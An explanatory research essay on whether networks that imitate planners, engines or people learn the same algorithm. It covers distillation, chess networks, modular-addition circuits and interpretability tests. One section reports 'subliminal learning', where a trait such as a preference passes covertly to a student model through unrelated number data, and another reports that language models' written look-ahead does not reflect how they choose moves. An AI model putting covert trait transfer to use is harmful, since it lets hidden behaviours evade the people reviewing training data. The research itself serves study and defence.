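| Myopic | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Full-tree | −1 | 0.5 | 18% |

The myopic model predicted the actual moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. The myopic model alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree model alone on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every language model. The no-tree model did worst, so the list of candidates in the text helps predict the choice. The language models wrote out deeper lines of play, averaging up to 3.5 moves deep, but they seem to have chosen their moves largely without using these lines. By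 contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that the search model predicted people's moves in this game better than a myopic one.

Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three language models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs that mentioned no later moves cut the rate to 2.5–4.5%. Also restoring the deeper analysis lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

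This is good evidence that the final choice doesn't need the deeper text, but weaker evidence that the deeper analysis never mattered. A paragraph that only calls a move strong counts as shallow, even if that assessment came from looking several moves ahead. The result also depends somewhat on how the positions are scored. With a more general set of patterns, γ was zero for ten of the language models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so deeper positions may have influenced those three somewhat. The language models might also look ahead internally without writing it down.

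A written record of an agent's search is therefore not proof that the agent chose by searching. Even if a predictor reproduced these texts word for word, including their long passages of apparent look-ahead, a simple score of the next position would still predict most of its choices better than the search it had written out.

### Testing the test

All these comparisons assume that the best-fitting candidate is the one that produced the choices. Researchers check this with model recovery. They simulate choices from each candidate, fit all the candidates to each simulated data set, and count how often the right one wins. The counts below are invented to show what the result might look like for a short experiment with 100 simulated participants of each type:

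| Choices came from | Planner fits best | Latent-state agent fits best | Habit learner fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 61 | 35 | 4 |
| Latent-state agent | 38 | 58 | 4 |
| Habit learner | 3 | 2 | 95 |

With these numbers, a good fit would be strong evidence for the habit learner but rather weak evidence for the planner. If the three types were equally common, only 61 of the 102 participants whom the planner fits best would actually be planners.

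Chen and colleagues ran this check with the full-tree and myopic models, using the trees of each language model. For 12 of the 13 language models, the fitting procedure identified the correct model, whichever of the two it was. The exception had the least data, 211 moves. The myopic model's better fit to the language models' moves is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the fitting procedure.

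But the check covers only the candidates someone has thought of. A researcher who lists only a planner, a habit learner and a mixture of the two could get a perfect recovery table and still classify Hare and Feher da Silva's confused planners as mixtures. Different players can also call for different candidates. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares the four-in-a-row search model, which searches to a depth of about five, with a new candidate that evaluates positions more simply and looks less far ahead. As its title indicates, the paper favors the shallower model for people who are new to a game.

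More data from the same task separates candidate algorithms slowly if their predictions are close, and not at all if the predictions are identical. Suppose the true algorithm chooses A 70% of the time and its rival predicts 72%. Each choice then provides an average of 0.0014 bits of evidence for the true one. If the true algorithm chooses A 80% of the time in a new version of the task and the rival predicts 20%, each choice provides an average of 1.2 bits, the same as 850 choices in the old version. Reversing the transitions in the two-step task has this kind of effect because it makes the planner and the latent-state agent prefer different actions. A network trained only on choices from the version with fixed transitions could learn either procedure and reach almost the same log loss.

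## Training a network on a known algorithm

Experimenters can more easily find out which procedure a network learns if they control the program that generates its training data. They then know how the program made every choice, including its mistakes, and can run it on as many new problems as they need to compare it with the network. Machine-learning researchers call the program the teacher, the network the student, and the training distillation.

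### Imitating a learner, early mistakes included

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used teachers that were still learning. These were reinforcement-learning algorithms, which improve by trial and error. In one task, Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It sees only its own position and discovers the goal by getting a reward there. The teacher starts out moving more or less at random and keeps adjusting its weights until it walks straight to the goal.

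The researchers collected 2,000 such learning histories with randomly chosen goals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each action from the preceding actions, positions and rewards. The transformer therefore had to match the teacher's early mistakes as well as its later successes.

The transformer's weights stayed fixed after training, but in a room with a new goal, it explored at first and then did better from one attempt to the next, using only the record of its own earlier attempts. It also learned a harder task with a hidden key and a hidden door. It did nearly as well as possible on this task, although fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible layouts had appeared in its training data.

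The first transformer needed the mistakes in its training data to learn how to improve. A second transformer, trained only on recordings of teachers that had finished learning, failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks. When both were given a recording of a half-trained agent, the second kept performing at about that agent's level, while the first improved until it was close to optimal. To predict a whole learning history, a network has to predict how the agent will improve on its previous attempt, and recordings of an expert contain no such improvement.

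The transformer learned a learning procedure, but it can't have been the teacher's, because the teacher learns by changing its weights and the transformer learns without changing its own. The transformer also needed fewer attempts than the teacher, though it ended up slightly worse. Part of its speed came from how the researchers recorded the data. In Dark Room, the teacher ran 100 agents in parallel and pooled their experience, so each agent's record shows faster improvement than its own experience would allow. In another test, the teacher had only one agent, but the researchers kept only every tenth attempt. To predict this record, the transformer had to make ten attempts' worth of progress in one, and it again learned faster than the teacher.

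A much simpler surrogate process might do well in Dark Room by going back to wherever it last found a reward, or trying somewhere new if it hasn't found one. Laskin and colleagues compared rewards rather than individual actions, so we don't know how closely the transformer matched the teacher's mistakes.

They did test one distribution shift. The teacher here was an algorithm that chooses among ten options by estimating each one's reward, adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and picking the option with the highest total. The rewards were mostly under odd-numbered options during training and mostly under even-numbered ones during testing. The transformer still did almost as well as the teacher. A habit of choosing odd numbers would have failed, so this is good evidence that the transformer had learned a general way of exploring.

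### Stockfish without its search

Unlike the records of improvement left by Laskin's teachers, a chess engine's evaluations show only the result of its search, so a student has to find its own way to compute that result. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single computer about 24 years. A transformer learned to predict the estimates from the position alone. To play, it predicts the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, with no explicit search.

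The largest version reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It reached 2299 against other programs, compared with 2713 for its teacher. To explain the gap between the version's two ratings, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs exploit tactical slips more severely.

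Other networks trained to imitate a search show a similar gap. The networks of AlphaZero and Leela learn which moves their own search prefers, and they can then play with or without that search. The table gives ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among the programs:

| Network | Playing without search | The search it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, 50 ms per move) |
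| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 (400 rollouts) |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 (400 rollouts) |

Later networks have not made the search unnecessary. Monroe and colleagues, whose Maia-3 predicts human moves, used the same architecture to train engine networks to predict how Leela's search divides its playouts among the possible moves. These networks made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and versions of Leela beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. But Leela still uses the network to guide a search, so the gain came from imitating the search more accurately and then running it.

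Some of the transformer's failures have little to do with how it computes. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect that a move will repeat an earlier position for the third time, which draws the game. It also plays indecisively when it is winning easily. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the training data didn't distinguish mate in three moves from mate in five. The transformer might start on one mate, switch to another and never finish the game. They fixed this by using Stockfish to help choose moves in such positions. A network trained on the number of moves to mate might not have needed this fix.

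The occasional tactical slips are more relevant, because Stockfish's search would normally catch them. They suggest that the student estimates the result of the search without carrying it out in full. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the transformer contains an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm, because it couldn't have memorized the answers. Only 14.7% of the test positions, and under 2% of the positions in a separate set of puzzles, had appeared in training. This is strong evidence against a lookup table but, as with Harwood's test, it doesn't show which computation the transformer performs instead.

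They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. Small networks solved 55% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. The jump between 4 and 8 layers is consistent with a network using successive layers for successive steps of a search, but also with any other computation that takes several steps.

These results don't test whether a network can match a planner's mistakes, because the targets were a strong engine's evaluations. A predictor of an error-prone player has to learn from the moves that player chose. Ruoss and colleagues also trained one small network only on Stockfish's chosen moves. It matched Stockfish's move 56.7% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a network of the same size trained on the evaluations. The difference seems to come mainly from the amount of data, since evaluating every legal move provides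 almost 30 times as many examples. Both networks often chose a different move from Stockfish, and the largest network played worse than Stockfish, which shows that many of its different moves were new mistakes.

### Stronger than the players it imitates

A network trained on human play can also fail to reproduce some of the players' mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers on Lichess games between weak players, whose algorithms are unknown but whose ratings indicate their strength. One transformer was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Like Allie, they were trained to predict the next move in a game record, with no reward for winning.

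How well these models play depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts. At lower temperatures, it raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales them to add up to 100%. For example, probabilities of 67% and 33% become 80% and 20% at a temperature of 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, the model always plays the move with the highest probability.

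At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player they had learned from. The third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500.

A vote among three players shows how this can happen. Suppose each of them always makes the same choice in each of four positions:

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Most common choice |
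|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good move | Good move | Blunder | Good move |
| 2 | Good move | Blunder | Good move | Good move |
| 3 | Blunder | Good move | Good move | Good move |
| 4 | Blunder | Blunder | The same blunder | Blunder |

Each of the three players finds the good move in two of the four positions. A model that matches the group's error distribution gives the good move a probability of two thirds in the first three positions and zero in the fourth. At a temperature of 1, it therefore chooses well 50% of the time, as the players do. Near zero, it picks the majority's move and chooses well 75% of the time. Every player makes the mistake in the fourth position, so no temperature removes it. If two of the three players had shared a blunder, a low temperature would have raised the model's chance of making it from 67% to 100%.

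Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every player is equally likely to have made the choice in each position, a model that matches the average of their choices can't outperform the best player when sampled at a temperature of 1. It can outperform the best player at a low temperature if its most probable choices are better on average than that player's.

The measurements fit this account. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only about two percentage points, but it rose by more than five in some positions, where the model had presumably avoided a blunder. Players' choices varied less in the data with higher rating limits, which may be why the third model didn't improve. That comparison covers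 only positions that came up more than 100 times, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game.

A predictor that matches a group's errors can thus contain more knowledge of good moves than any member of the group. The better moves are already the most probable ones in its output, so it doesn't need to contain a stronger player. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that they found errors being removed but no evidence of novel reasoning.

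The model could also have knowledge that changing the temperature doesn't reveal. It predicts the opponents' replies too, and in the fourth position some opponents will presumably punish the blunder. The model could learn to predict the refutation, yet still give the blunder a probability of 100%, because the players always make that move. A search that used the predicted replies might then avoid the blunder. This is one way adding search could strengthen a model that has learned only from people's games.

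### Students that could match their teacher but don't

In the examples so far, the student had a reason to differ from its teacher, such as a lack of time to search or a change in sampling temperature. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, removed most such reasons by giving the teacher and student the same architecture. The student could then have copied the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights.

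The teachers were image-recognition networks, and most of the experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every category, which contain far more information about the teacher's errors than its top choice alone. In one experiment with a standard network called ResNet-20, the student still disagreed with its teacher about the most likely category for around 23% of new pictures. That teacher was wrong about 29% of the time. If half of the disagreements were on pictures the teacher got wrong, the student would have missed almost two fifths of its teacher's mistakes.

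Copying does not explain all of the remaining agreement. In some experiments, students of a different teacher agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own students did. Some of this agreement is presumably due to chance, which Geirhos and colleagues' kappa corrects for.

Too little data might explain part of the disagreement, since more examples raised agreement on new pictures slightly. But the student also failed to match its teacher on the pictures it was training on, and agreement there fell as the researchers added artificial or altered pictures, reaching 60% with the most heavily altered ones. Going through the data 5,000 times instead of 300 raised agreement on the training pictures only from 79% to 83%.

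Stanton and colleagues therefore blame the optimization, the process that adjusts the weights. It gets stuck in a solution that predicts the teacher fairly well, although a perfect one exists. So a predictor's log loss can level off above its minimum even when the network could represent the teacher exactly.

Later work has found the same shortfall. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between students and teachers always stayed below 100%, although students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation when data were scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation makes a student language model's answers more like its teacher's than ordinary training does. But the students most like their teachers did not reliably perform best, so a student can evidently learn to do a task well without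 doing it the way its teacher does.

The exception in Stanton's experiments was a student that started close to the finished teacher. Its starting weights were a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% of the teacher in the mixture, the student still got stuck, but with 37.5% it reached almost 100% agreement. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial random weights did not help, presumably because the teacher had moved too far from them during training. Agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% when the student started from new random weights.

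### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher then changes only a little, the student can learn more than its training data seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a language model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second copy of the original model on the numbers, which never mention cats. The second copy becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) independently confirmed the general pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Cloud and colleagues had used, though the effects for individual animals differed somewhat.

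Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, that the teacher takes one small training step toward some goal, and that the student then takes a small step toward matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. For the usual squared-error measure, and to a close approximation,

overlap of the two steps ∝ average of (change in the teacher's output)²

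The overlap is positive if the two steps point in broadly the same direction in weight space. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the overlap is zero, the student also gets closer to the teacher's goal, even if the inputs are unrelated to that goal.

A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, is enough to show this. Its liking for cats is 2*u* + *v*, and its output on number problems is *u*. The teacher starts with both weights at 0. A training step toward liking cats moves it to *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.1, which raises its liking for cats to 0.5 and its number output to 0.2. A student with the same starting weights is trained to match only the number output, which raises its *u* to 0.2 and, as a side effect, its liking for cats to 0.4. A second student starts with *u* = 0.3 and *v* = −0.6, so its liking for cats also starts at 0, but matching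 the teacher's number output lowers its *u* to 0.2 and its liking for cats to −0.2.

The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes many. It gives the direction of the change but no minimum size, so the effect could be negligible. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas in the number experiments it is trained on only a sample of them. The theorem doesn't cover students with a different initialization, which might pick up the trait, its opposite or nothing.

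Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass to a student built on a different base model, but later results are mixed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students were trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The student built on that same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The student built on Llama named cats in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small language models that did not share their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. A common start is therefore not strictly necessary, but it seems to make the effect much stronger.

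Papers offer competing explanations for why the student's starting weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait alters unrelated outputs in an essentially random way that depends on the details of the weights, so only a student with similar details can learn the trait from those alterations. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the trait as a direction in the model's internal activity, which researchers can add to make the model show the trait. Traits that they couldn't produce this way, such as a love of giraffes, didn't pass to students either. Part of each direction is specific to one model, which would weaken transfer to another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common training shortcut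 that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, the effect depends on how the student is trained as well as on its starting weights.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words, a task closer to an algorithm than a preference for cats is. The teacher reached 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same model learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and its letter counting improved, while a control student that learned from the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. The first student was still far less accurate than its teacher, so it had acquired only part of the skill. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

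### What favors a copy

Starting a student network with weights close to the finished teacher's most clearly helped it become a copy of the teacher, both in Stanton's experiments with mixed weights and in subliminal learning. A predictor of people can't start this way, because a person has no network weights to share.

A network's behavior, at least, was easier to copy when the task was simple and data was plentiful. Stanton and colleagues trained a student network to imitate a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, giving the student several hundred thousand extra images. The two agreed on more than 99% of new digits, even though the student had started from random weights.

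Laskin's transformer learned to explore only when its data showed the teacher exploring and its input was long enough to cover several attempts. Even then, it learned a different procedure, because the teacher improved by changing its weights, while the transformer had to improve by using a few past attempts in its input. Training data that records only final choices leaves more room for a network to learn a different algorithm, and a limit on computation can make that necessary. The chess transformer had to produce each evaluation in a single pass through its layers, which is too little computation to repeat Stockfish's search, so it learned an estimate that was usually good but sometimes wrong in ways that Stockfish was not.

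A model trained on people's chess moves is similar to that transformer. Its training data includes the moves but not the thinking behind them, and it has a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. These experiments therefore give more reason to expect the model to learn a substitute for that thinking than a copy of it, at least for mistakes that follow a long calculation. When a mistake takes a person only a step or two of thought, the network has enough layers to run either one.

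## Looking inside networks that behave alike

A researcher with a copy of a trained network can record the activity of every unit, change any of it and see what happens to the output. Nobody can do this with a person. These experiments can distinguish procedures that behave identically, but more than one account of the network's algorithm may still fit all the results.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

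The best-studied case is modular addition, in which totals start again from zero at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers and described two procedures the networks seemed to have learned. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

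The "clock" procedure adds the angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 1 o'clock is at 30°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it has to multiply the two inputs together to add their angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The "pizza" procedure takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is fairly close to the center, in the direction of 15°. For 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, it is near the rim at 195°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the center. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line. Doubling either angle gives the direction of the answer, because 2 × 15° = 30° and 2 × 195° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. Each possible answer has its own line, so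 the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, without multiplying the inputs.

Both procedures give every possible answer *c* a score. For inputs *a* and *b* on a 12-hour face, the scores are

clock: cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))| × cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is the same for every *c*, so unless it is zero, it doesn't change which answer comes first. But it does change by how much. If we multiply the scores by 10 and turn them into probabilities with softmax, the right answer gets the following:

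| Sum | Difference between inputs | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 65% | 64% |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 65% | 31% |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 65% | 8% |

In the last row, the inputs are opposite each other and their midpoint is the center of the circle, so the pizza procedure gives all 12 answers the same probability. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also use several circles with the numbers in different orders, and two numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every sum right.

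If two such networks both add correctly, their top answers match for every pair of numbers, but their full output distributions can differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, on a scale from 0 (completely) to 1 (not at all). They found a value of 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

This rules out a plain clock in the first network, but a clock with an added step that multiplies its scores by the pizza's extra factor would produce the same outputs, making it a mimic of the type Anderson described. An internal test gave further evidence for the pizza. Because the pizza procedure uses only the midpoint, a small change to the network's representation of either input should affect the output in the same way. The similarity of the two effects, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 in the pizza network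 and 0.33 in the clock network.

### One algorithm or two

Two later papers question whether these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one more general method, in which each circle narrows down the answer and the circles together determine it. For example, the 59 numbers wrap three times around one circle in the pizza network. An answer that is wrong by 20 lands almost on top of the right one there and gets a clock score of 0.994 instead of 1. The numbers wrap 17 times around another circle, where the same wrong answer scores only 0.08.

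This is similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. The networks' version is only approximate, since 59 is prime and can't be factored into smaller numbers as 91 can. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They accept that clocks and pizzas can differ in computational details, and compare this to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a program uses a linked list or a queue.

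Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock procedure doesn't arise naturally in trained networks. They examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, the first-layer units belonging to one circle arranged the pairs of inputs in a flat disc, as the pizza procedure predicts, whereas the clock procedure would have put them on the rim. The units in both networks were also most active when the inputs were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza procedure.

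These findings concern the first layer after attention, so they don't remove the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs. But they make it more likely that the two networks differ only in degree. Whether the networks run the same algorithm then depends on how much detail we require them to share. They would probably fail Pylyshyn's test of strong equivalence, but they could pass a test that requires only the same kind of algorithm. That looser test is closer to what someone looking for a planner wants to know.

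### Look-ahead in a single pass

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's network, without the engine's search, looks ahead during the single pass through its 15 layers that produces a move. Each square of the board has its own activations in every layer, so researchers can see which squares matter.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not require looking ahead, and those that Leela's network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

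To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed position, a technique called activation patching. If the replacement made the right move much less likely, Leela was using information stored at that square.

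In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that had been changed, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

They also found that one number in layer 12 controls how much information one part of the network carries from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of this type.

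Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier used to test what information a network's activations contain. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. A probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%.

The interventions show that the network uses the information, which a probe alone can't show. Another experiment is evidence that the network works out a sequence of moves, rather than just treating h4 as an obvious place for an attack. Some parts of the network each follow the movements of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues took the parts that matched the piece due to land on the third move's square and blocked what they carried away from that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried. The network therefore seems to use what the piece could do from a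 square it hasn't reached yet.

Search also requires comparing different lines of play, so this is still not quite search. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines. Their puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

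*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs in the network of the fifth and even the seventh move, although a probe read the seventh poorly. Cruz studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. We would expect this from a network that compares lines, but a network that recognizes each good move separately might also fall back on its second choice.

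The mechanism varied a lot between types of position. The part of layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues had identified was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less important otherwise. But the network seemed to process the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, so it may use something more general than a separate method for each tactic, though nobody has yet described its full algorithm.

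### When look-ahead succeeds and the move is still wrong

The puzzles that Leela's network fails are more relevant to predicting mistakes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output.

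When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the puzzles the network failed to solve, look-ahead seemed to work normally. The third move's square was still unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the puzzles the network solved. The failures therefore may not come from looking too few moves ahead.

The late layers instead seem to favor safe moves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, but the network chose a quiet move in 68%. When the researchers adjusted layer 13 to reduce the effect of the opponent's threats on the network's choice, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, but it conflicts with the targets that the training method would set for these positions, because the search that produces those targets gives the right move an average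 of 93% of the weight.

With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of another set of puzzles, none of which it had previously solved at any layer, so the adjustment must do more than restore moves the network had already found. But the results are good evidence that a network can look far enough ahead and still make a blunder that seems shortsighted.

Suppose a chess player misses a sacrifice because she never considers it, and plays a quiet move instead. A predictor might give the quiet move the right probability by finding the sacrifice and then suppressing it in a late layer. Both would look ahead and choose the same move, but for different reasons. So finding look-ahead in a predictor is not enough to show that it reproduces her errors by the same process.

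Leela's network learned from the results of a search, which gave it more reason to look ahead than a network that learns from people's moves. The direct test would be to run these interventions on a predictor of human moves, in positions where people blunder. Maia-3 would be a good candidate. Monroe and colleagues gave it a similar design, with separate activations for each square, and it takes the players' ratings as an input. A researcher could therefore show it the same position twice, once with a rating of 1100 and once with 2500. If weaker players usually overlook a refutation two moves later, there are several possible results:

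| Signs of the refutation inside the network | Likely explanation of the predicted blunder |
|---|---|
| At 2500 but not at 1100 | The network looks less far ahead when it predicts weaker players |
| At both ratings, but overridden at 1100 | The network finds the refutation and suppresses it |
| At neither rating | The network uses heuristics, or the test missed its look-ahead |

The first result would be closest to what happens in a player who doesn't see the refutation. With the second, the predictor would contain better analysis than the player it imitates.

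### Several explanations can pass the same test

A network that behaves as one algorithm predicts may still be running a different one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to try every possibility. Their main example is a network that has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

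There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler operations:

| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* but not *b* | *b* but not *a* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes the third and fourth columns and returns 1 if the third is 1 and the fourth is 0. Another computes the fifth and sixth columns and returns 1 if either is 1.

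Researchers can test for such an algorithm by swapping activations between runs. Suppose we think a particular unit stores "*a* and *b*". We run the network on the inputs 1 and 1, record that unit's value, and put it into the same unit during a run on 1 and 0. The first algorithm then has a 1 in both of its columns and returns 0, although the XOR of 1 and 0 is 1. If the network's answer also changes to 0, the network passes this test. An algorithm gets a perfect score if its output matches the network's after every swap.

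Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their trained XOR network, and each got a perfect score in several different places. They also started from the network, looking for circuits (parts that could compute XOR without the rest) and then asking what the units in each circuit stood for. Many circuits worked perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A chess network can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more units where a match might be found, and nobody can check every unit. A researcher who finds that a predictor matches a planner should at least run the same tests for the most plausible heuristics.

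### A search loop and its unrolled copy

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much evidence each type of access to a network provides. In their simplest case, they compared two networks of four units that make random errors. One is recurrent, so its units feed back into one another, while the other is feed-forward, so signals pass through it in one direction. Two steps after the input, the two networks' outputs have exactly the same probabilities.

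Moore's theorem was about finite experiments, but here even an unlimited number of experiments would not identify the right network if we read only the output at that moment. Recording one interior unit, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 4.3 bits of evidence, so each recording of the one unit provides about a quarter of a bit. He and colleagues prove a general rule of this type. If a researcher is willing to be wrong with a probability of at most α, confirming a true claim about a mechanism takes on average at least

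log(1/α) / *D*

trials, where *D* is the average evidence per trial that the best experiment gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If *D* is zero, as it is for the outputs of these two networks, no amount of data is enough.

They also prove that for every recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs after any chosen number of steps. This is relevant to planners because programmers usually write a search as a loop. A three-step search might repeat the instruction "extend every plan by one action and add the reward" three times. Writing the instruction out three times in a row gives the same result without a loop. A transformer uses each layer once per pass, so any search within a single pass would have to take this unrolled form.

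The unrolled version is still a search, because it generates the same plans and compares them. Recordings that show no feedback in a predictor are therefore no evidence that it lacks a planner. He and colleagues were interested in feedback partly because a theory of consciousness depends on it, but the comparison of plans matters more for predicting an agent's choices. The two forms differ when more steps are needed, because a loop can run six times instead of three, whereas the unrolled search can't take more steps than its layers allow.

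Incomplete recordings can leave basic facts about a mechanism undetermined. In one example, a signal passes through two unrecorded units, each with some loss. The recordings depend only on the product of the two units' reliabilities, so 0.8 and 0.4 give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5. Longer recordings can't distinguish these cases, but setting one of the hidden units directly can. If a predictor's search ran through unrecorded units, researchers might likewise need to intervene on those units rather than record for longer.

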